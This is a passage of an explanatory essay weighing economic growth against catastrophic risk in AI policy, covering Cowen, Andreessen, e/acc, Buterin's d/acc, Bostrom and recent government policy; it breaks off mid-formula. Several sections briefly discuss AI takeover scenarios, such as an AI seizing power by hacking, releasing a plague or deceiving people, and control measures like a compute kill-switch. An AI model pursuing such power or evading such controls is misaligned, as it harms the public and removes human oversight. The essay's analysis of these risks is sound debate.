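# Should maximizing sustainable economic growth be the overriding aim of AI policy?

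## Tyler Cowen's argument for growth and how he applies it to AI

AI policy consists of the laws, subsidies, standards and public investment through which governments influence how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Its aims include prosperity, safety, a fair division of the gains and protection of the environment, and these can conflict. Some economists, technologists and governments hold the growth-first view that AI policy should put long-run economic growth above its other aims. Others hold that preventing catastrophe, sharing the gains or protecting the environment should come first, or at least limit the pursuit of growth. In this debate, sustainable economic growth means growth that can continue for a very long time because it does not destroy what it depends on.

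An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output rises in a year, usually adjusted for inflation. Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on earlier ones, so small differences in the rate become large differences in income over time. A discount rate is the percentage by which a calculation reduces the weight of future well-being for each year of delay. At 5% a year, a benefit 100 years away counts for less than 1% of the same benefit today. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

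Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has done much to develop the philosophical case for putting growth first. His book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) is a work of moral philosophy about growth in general. He has since written often about AI, basing his conclusions partly on the book and partly on separate judgments about technology and history.

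### The argument of *Stubborn Attachments*

Cowen starts from the problem that almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, and that economists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can add up the effects. In his summary of the book, the lead essay of a symposium in Cato Unbound (2019), he looks for a case in which adding them up is easy. He argues that life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone, as Denmark today is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930. When Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours questioned him in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Cowen said he had in mind a standard of living roughly three to five times higher. The premise therefore covers large gaps in wealth, but it does not settle whether a 3% rise in average income justifies harm to a minority.

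Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. If the United States had grown one percentage point less per year between 1870 and 1990, Cowen writes, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living. An income of 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches about 269 after 50 years, while one that grows by 2.5% reaches about 344, which is 28% higher. The faster-growing income would take roughly 225 years to become three times the other, so the argument depends heavily on how much people in the distant future count.

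Cowen thinks future people's well-being counts about as much as anyone's. He accepts discount rates for money, because a company has good reason to prefer a payment now to the same payment in 30 years, but he rejects them for well-being. With a rate of 5% or 7%, he told Wiblin, a nickel today can outweigh the survival of the whole world some centuries from now. He also argues that if astronauts traveled near the speed of light and returned far in the future, having aged only a little, nobody would think their welfare mattered less because their ship was fast. His argument doesn't require the discount rate to be exactly zero, as long as a much better and lasting future carries decisive weight in present choices.

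Cowen concludes from these premises that societies should maximize the rate of sustainable economic growth, and should treat this as a rule because each exception would leave future people much worse off. He limits the rule with absolute human rights, which make some acts wrong even if they would raise growth. In the book, he describes rights as a placeholder and does not set out their scope.

The wealth Cowen wants to maximize is also broader than gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces. His measure, Wealth Plus, adds leisure, household production and environmental goods to GDP. A factory that raises output while ruining a river may lower Wealth Plus. This definition makes the argument more plausible but harder to apply, since someone has to decide what a river or a free afternoon is worth. A reviewer at Saverocity objected that Cowen had only moved the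 moral dispute from which policies are right to how to calculate Wealth Plus. That objection seems fair for close cases, but it has less force where one society is several times richer than another on any reasonable measure.

Cowen favors a largely capitalist economy in which government supplies public goods, including environmental protection. He supports redistribution that raises growth, such as programs against malnutrition, and opposes it where it slows growth. In a second contribution to Cato Unbound's 2019 symposium *The Radicalism of Stubborn Attachments*, he added that governments should spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young.

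Cowen says the weakest point in his argument is the assumption that progress lasts. If history tends to undo improvements, growth would not bring the enduring benefits he claims for it. He told Wiblin that even with a 37% chance of such decline, progress would still dominate an expected-value calculation, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results.

### From growth to faster AI

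People who cite Cowen in debates about AI often fail to distinguish the claims that growth is very important, that it overrides other aims, and that governments should therefore accelerate AI. The premises above support the importance of growth and, if one accepts all of them, its priority over everything except rights. To conclude that governments should accelerate AI, one must also believe that faster AI development would raise growth, that the growth would last, and that the extra speed would not add much to the chance of a catastrophe that ends growth.

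Suppose that AI could raise growth from 2% to 2.5%, and that a government delays this boost by five years for the sake of safety. After those five years, income would stay about 2.4% lower than it would have been without the delay. A catastrophe that ended civilization would eliminate all later income. Judged by expected income alone, the delay is worth having if it lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Whether any delay would do so is a factual question outside the scope of growth ethics. Cowen's refusal to discount the future gives more weight to both the lasting loss from delay and the loss from extinction.

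The word "sustainable" already allows for this. When Wiblin asked why anyone should focus on the growth rate instead of on keeping it from falling to zero, Cowen replied that maximizing sustainable growth covers both. In his view, growth and stability mostly go together, because a poor country cannot defend itself against conquest and a stagnant one cannot pay for the science that might deflect an asteroid. Early drafts of the book had much more on existential risk, but he cut that material because other authors had covered it. He said he had never repudiated any of it.

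In a 2019 essay for Cato Unbound, the economist Eli Dourado imagined an action that would either triple the world's wealth or destroy civilization, at even odds. The action would raise expected wealth by 50%, but Dourado guessed that Cowen would refuse the gamble, and asked what general rule would explain the refusal. One possible rule was to avoid any risk of annihilation and be neutral about other risks. Another was to build some caution into the formula for Wealth Plus.

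Cowen limits his view in Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019). He does not want to maximize the expected value of civilization, and he places special weight on the costs of extinction. He would decline a double-or-nothing bet on the whole galaxy with a 51% chance of winning. Repeating the bet shows why. Each round raises expected value by 2%, so someone who maximizes expected value accepts every time, and after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. Cowen said that his book offers no solution for cases where growth and safety conflict. But he thought that better institutions improve both, and that most of the choices societies actually face are of this kind.

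He also wrote that his arguments apply best to the "cone of possible outcomes within current economic growth trajectories." AI's effects may well fall outside that cone. Many people who build AI expect either far faster growth than any country has known or a serious chance of disaster, and *Stubborn Attachments* gives little guidance on either possibility.

### "Radical agnosticism" and its critics

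In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen argued that most living Americans have known only a period of American dominance and slow technological change, and that AI ends this period. He said that nobody who saw the first uses of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about long-run forecasts for AI, treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as only a distant possibility. He also argued that people who debate the future at length talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the slow growth of something good.

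Cowen's policy conclusion also depends on his view that the old stability is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so it cannot be preserved. He expected AI to bring large benefits and thought it might help with other existential risks and could prolong American leadership. He also thought China might build the technology first if the United States waited, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. He concluded, "We should take the plunge." He did support research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and had funded some of it.

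The best-known reply is *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. He uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the mistake of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, the situation would be extremely uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring.

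Alexander then tried to strengthen the argument by considering three things Cowen might have meant, and he objected to each. The first was that no major invention has yet killed humanity, so the base rate is near zero. Alexander replied that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one, which makes the base rate look close to 100%. The second was that extinction is one scenario among a hundred and so has a probability of 1%. Alexander objected that this assumes the scenarios are equally likely, and that anyone can lengthen the list. The third was that a danger without proof counts as zero, which he compared to early assurances that no evidence showed the coronavirus spreading between people. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and asked for Cowen's number.

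This is a strong answer to the claim that uncertainty makes the danger small, but it is weaker support for any particular estimate. Alexander says total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%, but that figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Cowen had also not always responded to uncertainty by favoring boldness. When asked about genetic engineering in the 2018 Conversations with Tyler interview, he said most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried," because history had been tolerable so far and an event possibly more important than nuclear weapons was about to occur. The same reasoning fits AI, except that he thinks competition there leaves no alternative.

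The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen that stasis was impossible, but compared the situation to boarding an aircraft that may not land safely. If everyone must board some aircraft eventually, Mowshowitz argued, it makes sense to work on aircraft safety first. Mowshowitz also denied that the danger depends on one specific scenario, arguing that if machines more capable than people come to direct events, most of the possible results are bad for people, and a good result needs particular things to go right. Mowshowitz does not accept the plunge, despite sharing most of Cowen's enthusiasm for growth and dislike of regulation in other fields.

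According to Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher and investor, Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had neither reasoned historically nor dealt with China. Aschenbrenner tried to do both in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He treated artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, as the most powerful weapon ever made. He concluded from the history of such weapons that the United States must stay ahead of China and must also have reliable control of its AI, since false alarms during the Cold War nearly started a nuclear war. He thought nobody yet knew how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

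Aschenbrenner proposed a course between a shutdown and what he called "let 'er rip." He wanted a crash program of alignment research, modeled on the American drive for Covid vaccines, and independent tests that a dangerous model would have to pass before release. He thought a six-month pause would achieve little at the time. He also pointed out that Cowen had earlier said rapid AI progress was impossible to forecast, and that many of the people who forecast it correctly were now worried about control. Their success counts against the view that nobody can foresee anything useful about the technology, though it doesn't mean they are right about extinction. Aschenbrenner himself put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at around 5% over 20 years.

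Cowen has kept to his position. According to the conversation summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), he asked people worried about AI risk for a more convincing case and objected to their readiness to reduce freedom and empower the state. His August 2026 column in The Free Press asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, and answered "Not much." He argued that even if a financial bubble burst and large AI companies went bankrupt, the foundations of the technology would remain, just as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. The column makes a good case that a crash would not end AI, but it does not show that governments cannot affect its pace, and Cowen allows that the exact speed will vary with economic and political circumstances. If almost nothing can change the speed, there is also much less reason to adopt policies to accelerate AI.

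### The dispute over betting against markets

Cowen has also challenged people who fear disaster from AI to hold some position that gains when share prices fall. The journalist Tom Chivers replied that this missed the point. His median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, so betting against shares would be a terrible idea. He sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless.

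Cowen quoted this in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) and suggested that worried people keep most of their savings in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts. A put lets its owner sell at a fixed price. When that price is below the current one, the put is out of the money, which makes it cheap, but it pays only after a steep fall. Cowen argued that most disaster scenarios include a stage of alarm when the owner could collect. Since few people who worry about disaster buy such puts, he suspects that deep down they do not expect things to go so badly.

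Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, observed that the investment advice he had heard from people worried about AI safety was mostly to buy. They recommended the chip maker Nvidia and contracts that pay off when the whole market rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that it has a nontrivial chance of causing human extinction, and the transformation matters more to an investor. People who think AI is a bubble would make the opposite bet. Yglesias found it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view looks so much like optimism financially.

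If Aschenbrenner's 5% over 20 years is right, and markets crash in time for puts to pay out in half of those cases, the chance of collecting in any given year is about 1 in 800. Puts would also pay in ordinary crashes, and insurance can be worth buying at a loss, so Cowen's advice may be prudent. But a person with those beliefs could reasonably decline it. Whether someone owns puts is better evidence of whether they expect a crash with time to collect than of how likely they think extinction is.

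### How much growth is at stake

The case for taking risks with AI depends on how much growth it would bring, and Cowen expects less than most technologists do. In a keynote at a conference in May 2026, as summarized in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he put AI's effect at a rise in growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, limited by "human bottlenecks". He still calls the benefits enormous and regards AI as the main hope of avoiding a public debt crisis.

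Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They advise readers to think about levels of income before growth rates. The table shows what each rate would mean if it held for 15 years.

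| Yearly growth | Who gives the figure | Output after 15 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | The long-run US average | 1.3 |
| 2.5% | Cowen, as summarized by New Savanna | 1.4 |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas | 1.8–2.1 |
| 10–15% | Amodei, as quoted by Moll and Imas | 4.2–8.1 |

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In standard growth models, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains as long as people must work alongside them. If machines can replace the people, that limit disappears. But several conditions would all have to hold. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce rather than turn to personal services or goods that need scarce materials. Firms would need customers and reasons to invest. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain,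 and AI would have to automate research well enough to make technology advance explosively. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

Stanford economist Charles Jones explains the delay by "weak links": when production needs many different steps, the slowest ones limit the overall pace. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, notes that US growth has stayed near 2% for 150 years, through electricity, antibiotics and the computer. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, reports two of the article's examples. In the first, software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would give only a modest boost. In the second, AI replaces all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over 35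 years, that adds half a percentage point to annual growth, the same as Cowen's figure.

The long record of 2% growth is weaker evidence against an acceleration if AI, unlike earlier inventions, can eventually perform every task, and Jones himself thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible. The disagreement is largely about when the last bottlenecks will disappear. In Jones's work with Christopher Tonetti, as summarized by Markus' Academy, explosive growth arrives after about 75 years. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) notes that even Jones's fastest scenario reaches only 13% by 2040, and expects earlier automation to bring at least 30% by then.

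Jones also argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damage to a single link can do great harm. The growth comes only once AI can do nearly everything, whereas someone with an AI that excels only at software could already attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If that is right, a government that accelerates AI may face the dangers well before it gets most of the growth.

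Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has proposed growth as the test of AI. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella*, a 2025 interview, he dismissed companies' claims to have reached artificial general intelligence and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." This is a useful check on hype because it depends on whether customers across the economy gain anything. But GDP is a narrower measure than Wealth Plus. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research could give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and GDP would miss much of the value of those years.

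## The case for accelerating AI, and the governments that adopted it

Cowen recommends pressing ahead with AI partly because he thinks competition leaves no alternative. Other advocates of growth treat speed as a duty. The best known is Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the early web browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay for the firm, he called developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation." That October, he extended the case to technology and growth as a whole in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023).

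### Andreessen's argument that delay costs lives

Andreessen argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking, and natural resources have physical and political limits, so only technology can keep growth going. Growth pays for most of what people want from a society, including research, welfare programs and defense. AI matters more than other inventions because it adds to intelligence, which people use to make all the others. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture about 2% of the value of a new technology, while the rest goes to everyone else. If this is right, people die when useful AI is delayed, and Andreessen calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder."

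Economists broadly accept that technology drives long-run growth, and the fall in child deaths over the past two centuries is good evidence that the two together save lives. However, Andreessen exaggerates the record in the a16z essay when he claims that living standards have risen around 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. If a subsistence farmer lived on the equivalent of a dollar a day, the average person today would have $10,000 a day. Some progress has also come from giving up technologies. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, mentions asbestos and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and he counts voting and civil rights among the largest gains in history. The general record of technology is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular technology is safe to rush.

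The claim about murder also leaves out the lives AI might end. Fortune (2023) asked what Andreessen would say about those lives, and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a safety rule that delayed it by a year would result in 600,000 more deaths. Even counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. Those 600,000 deaths matter, but they are a decisive argument against delay only for someone who thinks the danger is close to zero or that delay would do nothing to reduce it.

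Andreessen thinks the danger is close to zero. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error," because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He argues that it did not evolve to fight for survival and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks what observation would prove the fear wrong, which is a fair question, although his own assurance is no easier to test. His argument that AI is not alive is weaker, because a chess program has no desires and still beats people who are trying hard to stop it. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The danger depends on what such systems do and whether anyone can stop them. Nielsen finds some reassurance in chess, where people still run the championships even though programs have been far stronger than them for years, but a chess program acts only on the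 board.

Andreessen's argument about regulation borrows an old comparison from economics with Prohibition in the 1920s, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. He thinks that people who sincerely fear AI are helping large companies that want rules too expensive for small rivals. He points to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail," and says those banks are now much larger. Favoring large companies is a serious risk for any licensing system, but it depends on how legislators write the rules. California's SB-1047, a bill that failed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing one. Such a threshold spares small firms, but it can go out of date quickly, since the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading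 model for about $6 million.

Andreessen advises readers to be suspicious of people who earn a living by warning about AI. His own firm invests in AI companies, so the same suspicion applies to him.

He does accept that criminals and hostile governments will use AI, and he would counter them with existing criminal law and AI built for defense. He fears Chinese dominance even more, and concludes that the United States and its allies should push AI into their economies as fast as they can.

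### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, argues for speed on different grounds. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, it began in May 2022 when a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, who founded the computing company Extropic. A writer who goes by Swarthy wrote the movement's original post. Two months after the announcement, Verdon's newsletter published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a quickly written list of the movement's ideas.

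The founders begin with the physicist Jeremy England's work in thermodynamics on how matter under a flow of energy can arrange itself to absorb more of it. They infer that the universe favors arrangements that capture usable energy and spread. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successive forms of this process, with markets moving resources toward the organizations that use them best. They also cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They conclude that society should let many firms and technologies compete. They think regulators cannot understand so complex a system and will mostly reduce the variety on which adaptation depends.

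Even if the physics is right, it does not show that anyone ought to help the process. A reader of the notes illustrated this with a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body would return nutrients to the ecosystem. The argument from Fisher has a different weakness. Competition improves a population by removing failures, which works well when one company goes bankrupt and others learn from it. It would not work if one failure could destroy the whole population, because nothing would be left to adapt.

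The founders' aims also differ from Cowen's. He wants growth because it makes human lives better, but only if it is sustainable and respects absolute rights. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, and they do not discuss individual rights. Some call themselves post-humanists and expect intelligence to leave biology behind as it spreads to the stars. They could be satisfied with a future in which only machines flourished, which would be a disaster on Cowen's view.

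Andreessen's position is closer to Cowen's. He says machines serve people, defends free speech and individual choice, and wants abundant nuclear power so that growth need not harm nature. But he lists "sustainability," "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of what he calls a campaign against technology, while Cowen includes sustainability in what he wants to maximize.

### Disagreements among advocates of growth

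Writers in progress studies, which examines why living standards rise and how to make them rise faster, share much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. But Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, treats safety as one of the achievements of progress, as with safer cars and cleaner water. In 2023 he proposed ranking technologies by how much care they need, from those nobody can use safely to those nobody can use to do serious harm. On this view, a safety rule can be part of progress, and the dispute is about where AI belongs on the scale.

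James Pethokoukis, in *AI acceleration*, argues that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all," partly because faster growth might shorten the dangerous period. He opposes a broad slowdown but distinguishes it from targeted regulation, such as Aschenbrenner's proposals for better security at AI laboratories, a partnership between government and industry with proper oversight, and an agreement among democracies to stop the technology from spreading to adversaries. Most of these measures guard against theft and foreign rivals and would do less about a model that its own makers could not control.

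By August 2026, in *FP! Week In Review #43*, Pethokoukis (2026) was considering whether a slowdown might come anyway. He still favored progress and doubted that government would do much to delay it, citing political polarization, competition with China and the record of social media regulation. But more than a thousand people in the industry had just signed a letter asking Washington to help limit how fast the most capable AI advances. He wondered whether forecasters had already allowed for a slowdown, which might explain why prediction sites kept moving back their dates for human-level AI.

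The abundance movement consists of writers and think tanks who want government to remove barriers to building and inventing. The Institute for Progress in Washington supports faster permits for data centers and power plants, federal testing of advanced models, and limits on chip exports to China. The Niskanen Center argues that a growing economy needs a competent state as well as open markets, which leaves room for an expert regulator. The Abundance Institute is more skeptical of new rules. It opposed SB-1047 and wants Congress to stop states from writing their own AI laws. All three want more building, but people who call for "abundance" differ on which safety rules they accept.

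Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has moved further than any of them. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicted that intelligence and energy, the two resources Andreessen wants to drive "to infinity," would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Even then, he made this conditional on solving alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In September 2026 he backed a call by Anthropic's Amodei for a slowdown. Two months later he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Such an agreement could protect the leading companies from competitors, as Andreessen would expect. But it would also restrict them, and it shows that a belief in AI's enormous benefits can lead to a demand for limits.

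### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced d/acc in 2023 as a way to speed up some technologies ahead of others. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) rejects a general slowdown because he thinks that technology and growth have done immense good and that whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons.

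His reasoning turns on the relative cost of attack and defense. Where attack is cheap, he expects repeated catastrophes, or a protector who takes power and keeps it. Where defense is cheap, people can live alongside dangerous inventions without such a ruler. He therefore wants money and talent to go first to protective technologies that do not put a central authority in charge:

- against disease, air filters, wastewater monitoring, cheap virus detectors and vaccines with openly published designs;
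- against hacking, secure hardware and software that comes with a mathematical proof that it works as intended;
- against manipulation, prediction markets and Community Notes, the system through which users of X add corrections to posts;
- against physical disruption, solar panels and batteries that keep working if a central grid fails.

Buterin expects that an AI trying to seize power would hack computers, release a plague or deceive people, so these defenses would also protect against AI. He prefers AI tools that respond to a person over agents that act independently.

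He illustrates the effect with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Filtered air has already slowed the virus, and pocket testers warn people when to wear a mask or stay home. If each patient would still infect two others, but 60% of people follow the advice and never pass the virus on, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Research that might produce a dangerous virus is then less of a threat, even though nobody has stopped it.

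Buterin found one objection to his 2023 essay especially compelling, which was that defenses might take decades to build while superintelligence might arrive in five years. His first answer is to hold those who use, offer or develop AI legally liable. He also suggests holding owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment, which would give every hospital and power company a reason to secure its computers.

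If liability proved too weak, he would build the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He was not asking for such a cut in 2025. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a trusted chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives three signatures each week, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so a government could not easily exempt its own army. Consumer devices would be exempt.

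This answers Andreessen's point that AI is only "math and code," because the most powerful systems also need large numbers of specialized chips. But all three signatures are necessary, so any one of the three bodies could shut down the world's large-scale AI, which fits poorly with a philosophy of dispersing power. The method also wouldn't work for long. Buterin expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier, and he calls both liability and the hardware switch stopgaps while better defenses develop. In March 2026, he still preferred the switch to Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt the construction of large data centers, according to *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2026).

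The defenses also need funding. Nielsen observed that markets tend to provide too little safety and that Buterin had not explained how to correct this. Buterin has since proposed new ways to fund projects that benefit everyone. In one, jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgments to thousands of others.

A deeper objection is that many technologies serve both attack and defense. An AI that finds flaws in software helps owners fix them and thieves exploit them. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with an imaginary country that builds impenetrable walls. The essay defines the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's. The walls raise the overall balance with one neighbor to 3:1, which favors defense. Another neighbor has contagious biological weapons but has never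 used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, and the balance with this neighbor becomes 1:50. The geometric mean of the two is about 1:4, so a purely defensive project has made the region more favorable to attack. The essayist also notes that missile defenses can be destabilizing, and trusts alliances and capable institutions more than inventions.

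The essayist still finds some defensive work very promising, especially in biology. Air filters protect people from a lone terrorist, who gains no similar advantage from them. But even filters could make a government less afraid of its own biological weapons, so Buterin's method requires judging who the likely attackers are.

### What governments did from 2023 to 2026

Governments first met to discuss AI because of its dangers. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Britain set up an institute to test such models.

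By early 2025, investment had become the main subject of government discussions about AI. In January, the British government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which includes special zones for data centers and a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030. In February, France hosted the next major summit, which it called the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

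The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Officials promised to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centers and promote exports of American AI. Despite the title, they also planned to test the most capable models for national security risks. In November the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028, after complaints that the law held back European companies.

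China's leaders say they want to pursue development and security together, and they put development first. Their "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a goal of more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. China also requires companies to register public chatbots and submit them to security assessments, so a government can promote rapid adoption while tightly controlling chatbots' output.

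American policy became less uniform in 2026. In June the US government temporarily withdrew frontier models. By December members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None has become law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release.

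Few of these policies resemble what Cowen recommends. He judges growth over centuries and counts leisure and the environment as wealth, whereas the governments' targets mostly concern domestic investment, computing capacity and adoption by 2030 or sooner. Britain comes closest, because ministers argued mainly from weak productivity and cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise British growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. The American plan aims mainly to stay ahead of China. Cowen could defend part of that aim, because he thinks a country needs strength to protect lasting growth and counts American leadership among AI's possible benefits.

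The two aims conflict most clearly over chip exports. The Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which reduce growth there to protect an American lead. Someone who wanted the highest sustainable growth for humanity could support those limits only if they believed that the lead makes war, tyranny or an AI catastrophe less likely.

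## Growth weighed against the risk of extinction

### Future generations and people now alive

Longtermists hold that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Like Cowen, they refuse to discount future well-being, but many of them conclude that safety matters far more than speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

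Bostrom says a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space to cut the risk of extinction by a single percentage point. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each one, every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives, but extinction would prevent all the lives that could ever exist there. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of even a billion years is 10 million years, whereas policy can change the date of settlement by only years or decades.

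*Summary* (Harris 2023) outlines the philosopher David Thorstad's challenge to the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value. That value depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. If each century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last only about five centuries, and escaping one disaster would mostly leave people exposed to the next. Bostrom's figure depends on the risk eventually falling almost to zero.

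Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, makes a different objection in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He argues that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed everyone could go on to build a civilization and settle the galaxy. He therefore counts the loss as the eight billion people now alive, which would be a terrible disaster but one he can compare with the lives AI might save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in the meantime. Cutting the risk to eight billion people by one point would prevent 80 million expected deaths, so his conclusion follows if AI could prevent most deaths soon after it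 arrives.

The obvious reply is that a civilization of machines might have no conscious experience and so no value. Barnett sees no reason to think that only biological brains can be conscious. He adds that a delay only postpones the same outcome unless it permanently changes who controls the future. His second point is better than his first, because even someone who gives machine civilization a 50% chance of being as good as ours must still count half of Bostrom's loss, which is still astronomical.

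Barnett also thinks that extinction from AI is very unlikely and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. He argues that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. A reader called titotal replied that people adapt more easily to gradual change than to sudden change. These examples are a good argument for using AI, but they give little reason to release the next model sooner.

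Bostrom has since examined the question from the standpoint of existing people alone. He had already said in 2003 that this view has to balance speed against safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, more than the 40 people have now. If medicine developed by superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

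Those limits compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. It is longest when safety research moves fairly slowly, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and waiting achieves little if there is almost no progress. He favors moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The 97% figure proves little by itself, since few people would trade 40 fairly secure years for a 3% chance of 1,400. Bostrom accounts for this in later calculations by giving each additional year less value, and he still finds that high risks are often worth taking.

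### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, who expects weak links to slow AI's benefits, has put the choice into a model. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. Each further year raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability δ of extinction. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v* ≤ *g*,

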